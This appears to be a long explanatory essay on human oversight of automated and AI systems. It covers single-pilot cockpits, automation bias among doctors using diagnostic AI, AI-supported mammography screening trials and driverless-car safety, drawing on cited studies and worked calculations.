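Grogginess can impair the second pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the pilot flying can't count on immediate help. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. The pilot flying may also need the toilet. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between visits, which is less than the longest planned spell alone.

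Some of the results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had just been resting. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers also had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. A failure to show equal safety is weaker than evidence of danger, but when an arrangement already works, it seems right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further.

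Flight 447 shows both the value and the limits of a second pilot. The copilot who was not flying saw that the aircraft was climbing and said so, a warning that a lone pilot would not have had. But neither copilot recognised the stall. The captain, called back from rest, had missed the start of the emergency, and the BEA thought it was very difficult for him to work out what was happening.

### Who pays for a skill that is seldom used

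Even if training works, a company may decide that it isn't worth the money. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) built an economic model of this decision in *Managing the Human Fallback*. The model covers companies that use AI, not aviation in particular.

The model has two periods. In each, an AI does a task better than the worker, but it sometimes fails, and the worker then has to do the task alone. The company chooses how much to involve the worker. Involving the worker more lowers current output but maintains or builds skill for the next period, while a worker who is left out loses skill. Every company pays the same market wage for a given level of skill, so none can keep its workers by paying more.

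A company whose workers can't leave has less reason to invest in their skill when its AI is more reliable, because it needs them as a fallback less often. But a more reliable AI also makes that skill harder to maintain, because workers get some of their practice when the AI fails. To keep skill constant, the worker must take part in a share of the work equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill fades and φ is the rate at which the worker learns. In one of the model's examples, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. If the AI fails 45% of the time, the worker must take part in 57% of the work. With the same rates and an AI that fails 1% of the time, the worker would have to take part in 98%.

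Workers who can change employers add a second problem, because they take their skill with them. In one example, one of two identical companies ends up involving its workers fully, while the other leaves everything to the AI. Workers then choose again between the two employers, and the second company benefits from skill developed at the first. Over the two periods, the second company earns 7.732 per worker, about 3.6% more than the 7.465 earned by the company that did the training.

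The size of that gap doesn't apply to airlines, because the AI in the example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second. The model also doesn't always predict too little investment. If workers care enough about what a job will teach them, a company may offer training to attract them. But Singh and colleagues show that when workers care little about this, competition for them leads companies to invest no more, and often less, than a company whose workers could not leave.

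The only loss in the model is also the output a company loses when the AI fails. A plane crash kills passengers, so an airline that considered only its own finances could spend too little on fallback skill even if its pilots never left. Compulsory training helps with both problems because every airline has to pay for it, so none can save money by leaving it to competitors. The FAA's advice to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights lacks this effect because an airline can ignore it and still hire pilots who have practised elsewhere.

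## Doctors supervising a diagnostic AI that fails

When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected, the pilots knew that it had stopped working. A diagnostic AI can fail without warning, because it may keep giving answers while more of them are wrong. Doctors then have to notice the failure before they can take over, so they need the judgement to supervise the AI as well as the skill to diagnose without it.

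### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether doctors notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. In it, 48 people listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

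The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its answers by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. Afterwards, six participants (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked about changes.

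The participants resisted some of the bad advice, since they were right more often than the AI in each of the last three blocks. But they would have done better without that advice. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these first answers did not measurably fall. Tiredness and the mismatched pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the decline, because both should have affected the first answers too. In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, participants would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

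### Why judging first did not help

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think when they decide instead of letting them rely on a shortcut. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose. Schlicker and colleagues expected that participants who had already committed to a judgement would be better at spotting wrong advice.

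Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw it first. The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, and in the last block those who judged first scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for the others. It is less clear that judging first did harm. The groups' results diverged across the four blocks slightly more than chance would explain (p = 0.037), but a simple test on the published averages for the last block alone gives a p-value of about 0.09.

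Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute the failure to a drop in participants' confidence. As the AI got worse, participants became less sure of their own first answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell before their trust in the AI did. They seem to have taken each disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong.

This was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the AI should be right in six out of seven disagreements, and the doctor does not change those odds by answering first. The doctor could have detected the failure by noticing that disagreements had become too common. The two should disagree about roughly two recordings in ten, but an AI that was always wrong would disagree with this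 doctor about eight in ten. Participants would have had to keep count to notice, and the procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe did not include telling them the right answers. Bainbridge's plant operators were in much the same position when deciding whether to overrule a computer.

The experiment has several limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and the AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault might come and go or affect only some patients. The researchers also tested one small task in isolation. A doctor in a clinic might catch a wrong answer by examining the patient or looking at other results, but would also be busier and more tired. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience. Experience made no difference to the results, but with 11 experienced doctors in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

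### Where cognitive forcing changed decisions

Cognitive forcing had worked better in an earlier experiment with laypeople. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Those in the cognitive forcing conditions had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

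Having to choose, wait or click made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they still accepted some when they would have decided better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who like effortful thinking, so these designs might help a hospital's careful doctors more than its careless ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls this trade-off a central challenge for designers, since too much friction adds mental load and can reduce performance.

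In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists a task from their normal work, which was to identify which of 33 findings appeared in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their first answers, so they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its good advice, and this AI was more accurate than they were. Answering first took no extra time overall, but it made radiologists less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which removes a useful check.

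The radiologists kept their first answers, whereas many of Schlicker's participants gave theirs up. This might be because the radiologists were reading the kind of image they read every day, while only a sixth of Schlicker's participants had used digital heart recordings before. If so, cognitive forcing helps people who are already confident in their own judgement to resist wrong advice, but it also makes them more likely to reject correct advice.

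### How much experience protects

The best-known measurement of automation bias in doctors comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

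*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. The table shows how often they rated a scan as normal when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI finding |
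|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both studies, wrong advice reduced accuracy less among experienced readers. This supports the claim that people need to know a task well to supervise it, which is central to the argument from supervision. But even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. The aneurysm study found no such loss of accuracy among its most experienced readers, but its percentages are based on only 30 ratings per group.

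The mammogram figures do not estimate what happens in hospitals. They compare the radiologists' performance on images with right advice and images with wrong advice, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. As Sánchez notes, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. In a large Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it.

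When an AI misses something, the error may be harder to resist, because the reader sees no suggestion to disagree with. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This test was also small and included an unusually large number of AI errors.

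Doctors also defer to human experts. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the AI with a senior colleague who is sometimes wrong would therefore not by itself solve the problem. Unlike a colleague's mistake, though, a single fault in the AI can mislead every doctor in the hospital at once.

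### Doctors advised by language models

An endoscopist can check a box on the screen by looking inside it, but checking a language model's fluent written diagnosis can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with ordinary reference sources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

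Better design may recover some of that loss. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 doctors on the same kind of written cases, using a version of GPT-4 that set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they consulted it first. The order made no significant difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

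Part of the reason may be that the AI was also influenced by what it saw first. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. Yet when it had already received the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who judges first should therefore keep that judgement from the AI until it has answered too. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

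In Everett's trial the AI made only its own mistakes, but Qazi and colleagues inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group of doctors, on three of six cases. All 44 doctors in their trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the doctors exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether training reduces the harm, but the course clearly did not prevent it.

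*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports more success with a warning system. All 72 doctors in this trial could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors were relying on AI to supervise AI. The warnings may work less well outside a trial, because another model may easily spot an error that a researcher planted but can miss one that comes from a mistaken belief both models share.

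In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), language models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the gains. The less experienced doctors may also be the least able to tell when the advice is wrong.

Doctors in real clinics may be less easily swayed by AI than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in which notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

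### When two judges beat the better one

These trials fit a pattern found across many fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

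Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, outscoring people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying bird pictures, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the two together 69%.

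Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is a reason to keep reviewers skilled, but it also means that a hospital cannot assume reviewers will still help once the AI is clearly better than they are. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Dividing the work beforehand, so that the person and the AI each do only the part they do better, might avoid the problem, but only three experiments tried this and their results were inconclusive.

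Showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer made no significant difference on average. Dratsch had suggested similar remedies to RSNA, the North American radiology society: displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply that most of these experiments never gave people a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis told participants the correct answers in any condition. When people got explanations but no such feedback, people working with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. They scored 0.30 above it when they got both, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there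 may have been no gain. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

The objection is still plausible. Schlicker's participants might have stopped deferring to the AI if someone had told them after each recording whether the AI was right. In medicine such feedback is often slow, especially after a missed cancer.

### An illustrative calculation

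A little arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can make a good AI's results worse. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from a study. Suppose that the AI gives a wrong answer in a share e of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but also overturns a share f of the AI's correct answers. The error rate after review is then:

e × (1 − c) + f × (1 − e)

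The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. Review reduces the total only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e).

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers (f = 0.02). If the AI errs in 5% of cases, review lowers the error rate to 4.4%. If the AI errs in only 1%, review raises the error rate to about 2.5%, because the AI makes so few errors that the reviewer introduces more than they remove. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above f / (c + f), which is about 3.8% here.

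In the first block of Schlicker's experiment, the AI was wrong 10% of the time and the participants were wrong 18.5% of the time. The participants must therefore have rejected at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers, even if they caught none of its errors. If they caught all of its errors, they must have rejected about 21% of its correct answers.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. With an AI that errs in 1% of cases, review would still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer caught were, on average, more than about four times as harmful as those the reviewer introduced. Missing a cancer may well be that much worse than calling a healthy patient back for another test. Because e may differ between kinds of case, a hospital could also limit review to those in which the AI errs most.

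Review also gives some protection against a breakdown. If a fault raised the AI's error rate from 1% to 50%, the reviewer in the example would cut it to 26%, provided that they stayed as alert as before. On ordinary days, though, the same reviewer adds about 1.5 errors per 100 cases. With these numbers, review reduces total errors only if the AI is broken on more than about one day in 17. A hospital that could detect the breakdown some other way, and switch the AI off, would do better.

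### Testing the reviewer and watching the AI

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers do. To estimate c, it can mix cases with known answers into their ordinary work, attach a wrong AI answer to each, and count how many the reviewer corrects. It can estimate f the same way, using correct AI answers. The hospital has to remove these cases before anyone acts on them.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainees reading breast images, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But a trainee might have given the same wrong answer alone, so if the hospital scores its reviewers this way, it should also have them judge some similar cases without the AI.

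Planted errors should also be rare, because people who expect a mistake in every third case will look harder than they normally do. At one planted error per 100 cases, a reviewer would need to read 2,000 cases to see 20. If the reviewer caught 10, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. As with endoscopists' detection rates, pooled results would be more informative than a score for each doctor.

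Override rates are easier to collect, since software can log every time a doctor rejects the AI's answer. Sánchez proposes studying them as a safety indicator but warns that they are ambiguous. The reviewer in the example would override about 2.5% of answers from an AI that errs in 1% of cases. If the AI erred in 5% of cases and a careless reviewer caught only a tenth of those errors, the reviewer would override 2.4% of answers. The hospital could not distinguish the two situations from the log, even though 2.5% of answers would be wrong after review in the first and 6.4% in the second. A sudden change in the rate is more useful because it gives the hospital a reason to investigate.

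Some AI failures are nearly impossible for an individual doctor to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could have worked out those rates from their own experience.

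Schlicker and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital might divide the work for an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans. Radiologists would correct errors in individual scans, a senior radiologist would audit decisions, and a clinical safety officer would watch for a gradual decline in the AI's performance.

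Cognitive forcing could help that safety officer even if it does not improve the doctor's own decision. If doctors record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, the hospital can track how often the two disagree. For the doctor who is right 80% of the time, disagreements would rise from 22% to 44% of cases if the AI's accuracy fell from 96% to 60%. One doctor could easily miss that over ten patients, but it would be obvious across several hundred. Schlicker and colleagues add that making independent judgements may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes time. To save some of that time, a hospital could ask for them on a random sample of cases. New staff or a different mix of patients could also increase disagreement, so someone would have to check the disputed cases against later test results, and have the authority to switch the AI off if it was at fault.

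## Breast screening and driverless cars with less human control

Requiring a human to decide wherever lives are at stake can cause deaths. If an AI makes few enough mistakes, even a conscientious reviewer can introduce more errors than they remove. The rule also takes up the time of experts who are in short supply, and it can leave everyone relying on a person who has stopped paying attention. Some of the best evidence for this comes from breast screening and driverless taxis, where researchers have compared more and less human control across large numbers of real patients and journeys.

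### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

Two radiologists reading the same breast scans find more cancers than one. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 women screened. To find that extra cancer, a second radiologist has to read all 2,300 women's scans, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

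Even two radiologists miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. When researchers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of interval cancer cases. Researchers use the number of interval cancers to judge how well a screening programme works, because a programme that misses fewer cancers should have fewer of them.

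### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after they had looked at the unmarked scan.

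In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. The trial therefore compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists, and did not test AI alone.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

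| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening than the control group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Its rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload, and the upper end of the confidence interval is only just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that replacing most second readings with AI did not do much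 harm, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. This comparison may overstate the AI's benefit. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, but by the end of the follow-up doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening with AI had found 76 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer had appeared between screenings. Many of the roughly 65 extra cancers were probably caught early and would otherwise have shown up at a later screening. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused the woman any trouble. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. However, about half of these 23 were high-grade,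 and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The trial's published results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

In the experiments on automation bias, wrong advice badly misled radiologists. Lång and colleagues expected the AI to influence readers in the MASAI trial too, and designed the trial to make use of that influence. Radiologists were meant to call back fewer healthy women when the score was low and look harder when it was high. This seems to have worked, perhaps because the scores were usually right. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the 1.2% of scans to which the AI gave the highest risk scores contained 56% of the cancers found in the AI group. Lång and colleagues warn that readers may come to rely on the AI too much once it has a reputation for safety.

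### Scans that no radiologist reads

MASAI's interim analysis also provides a rough estimate of what the remaining radiologist contributes on low-risk scans. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored between 1 and 7, or about one per 5,000 readings. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read such scans for about 100 hours to find one cancer.

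The screening programme for the Copenhagen region has similar figures from routine use. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) describes a system in which AI reads low-risk scans first and one radiologist reads them second. Among 53,438 low-risk scans, radiologists called back 215 women, of whom 14 had cancer. The human reading helped those 14 women and gave the other 201 a false alarm. Leaving aside the radiologists' time, it did more good than harm if missing a cancer is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Many patients would say it is. A hospital might still find more cancers if its radiologists spent that time on other patients.

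All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous scan. The radiologists could compare the two scans, but the AI was given only the latest one. Newer software might remove that disadvantage, although the evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which giving an AI the earlier images did not significantly change its accuracy.

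A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to testing screening without a radiologist. As Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI labelled low-risk scans as normal by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial as paired, meaning the same 31,301 women's scans also went through ordinary double reading. The AI method found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 6.3 for double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 63.6%. It also raised the share of women called back from 4.8% to 5.5%.

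Those extra callbacks use up some of the time saved. Vejborg estimates that testing one woman who is called back takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. For every 1,000 women in Córdoba, the AI method saved about 1,270 readings and added seven callbacks. Those callbacks would take as much work as 210 to 350 readings, so most of the saving would remain. Some women could still be worse off, because a method that finds more cancers overall may miss a few that two radiologists would have caught.

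Several programmes now use AI in place of one reader while keeping the other. *One AI, one radiologist* (Nicholls) describes a Stockholm hospital that has done so since June 2023. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reports that the Australian state of New South Wales is doing the same for women's first screening mammograms. Vara's certificate allows a clinic to go further and drop the radiologist for normal scans, but it does not show that any screening programme has done so. The Córdoba trial tested dropping the radiologist for these scans more directly than Vara's largest published study, but with different software.

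Some radiologists would go further. Christiane Kuhl, who works in Aachen, told AuntMinnieEurope that AI should take over reading screening mammograms altogether, since "algorithms do not get tired, frustrated, or bored". The evidence for this is less consistent. In a simulation on 114,421 Danish women, Vejborg's team set an AI to catch as many cancers as experienced radiologists did. The AI would have given 5,825 women a false alarm, and the radiologists 2,107, though that version of the software is now out of date. In the Stockholm hospital's trial of 55,581 women, which used a different AI, the AI alone found 246 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The AI also led to about half as many callbacks, but radiologists discussed the scans it flagged before they called anyone back. Letting an AI clear the scans it rates safest is therefore easier to defend than letting it decide about all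 of them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

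The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched classifications several times. With each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians in the road away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified the danger, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before any sharp response, to avoid braking for false alarms. The car began to slow and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her, at 39 miles an hour.

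Uber was relying on the operator to handle this kind of emergency. It kept the Volvo's own automatic braking switched off whenever its software was driving, and some months earlier it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator had looked down at her phone for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

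Bainbridge's point about monitoring applies to conscientious people too, so a more conscientious operator would not necessarily have solved Uber's problem. An ordinary driver has to keep steering and braking, and soon notices if their attention slips. The Tempe operator could look away repeatedly without consequence, and each uneventful minute gave her more reason to think she could. The investigators called this automation complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

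Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator was the only person prosecuted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone quite well, although she was negligent.

The Tempe crash shows that a company can't make an unsafe system safe by putting someone in the seat and telling them to watch. It does not show that the car would have been safer empty, because the car would still have hit Herzberg without an operator.

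### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no one in the driver's seat. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covers driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

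Per mile, Waymo's cars were in about 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes, so the true reduction could be as small as 39%. The biggest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

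To build the human benchmark, Kusano and colleagues counted police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, then divided by the miles those vehicles had driven. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drove most. They also raised the human injury rate, because companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the federal regulator, while people often do not report theirs to the police. For this they used a government estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be roughly 70% lower than the human rate.

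One objection to this comparison is that the researchers work for Waymo. Another is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, whereas someone who takes a Waymo might otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver and modern brakes. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed the second objection with a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models, but Waymo researchers worked on this study too. Neither result is much evidence about safety in snow or on motorways, because the cars had driven mostly on city streets in mild climates.

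The mileage is also too small to compare deaths. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

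Waymo employs people who help its cars remotely. When a car's software cannot determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it can send them pictures and request help. They answer or suggest a route, and the car continues to drive itself. The car makes the decisions most likely to kill someone, such as when to brake to avoid a collision, without human help, because it cannot wait several seconds for a reply.

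Remote staff can fall behind when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first sent the remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo later explained that the surge of requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. The company had not planned well enough for hundreds of cars needing help at the same time.

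### When less human control is defensible

Reducing human control was defensible in these cases because feedback came often enough to show whether it had made things worse. A taxi company knows about a crash the same day, and a screening programme learns within weeks whether a woman it called back has cancer, though it learns much more slowly about the women it cleared. A programme that lets AI clear scans alone could ask radiologists to read a random sample of them, but this would be a poor way to count missed cancers. At one cancer per 5,000 low-risk scans, a sample of 1,500 would most likely contain none. The sample could reveal a gross malfunction, but to measure a modest loss of accuracy, the programme would have to count interval cancers over several years.

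The outcome also has to be something people can count and mostly agree on, such as an injury or a cancer. This can be hard even in screening because of overdiagnosis, since nobody can tell which woman's cancer would have stayed harmless. Most AI research in radiology doesn't measure what happens to patients. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies; 18 were retrospective and none assessed patient outcomes. It concludes that the evidence supports AI only under supervision. That is fair for radiology in general, but MASAI's count of interval cancers gives screening a stronger case than most other uses.

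A system also needs a defined operating range, and it has to hand over or stop when it leaves that range. Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has mapped and tested. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI did not read 10.4% of the mammograms it received because they met its exclusion criteria. A coding error in an old computer system kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI. Radiologists were reading all the scans anyway, so no woman went without a reading. A clinic that had let most of its radiologists go would have had a backlog. Test results from one range may not hold in another. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a review of deep-learning studies in which performance fell by 6% on average, and by 44% in the worst case, when researchers tried the software on data from elsewhere.

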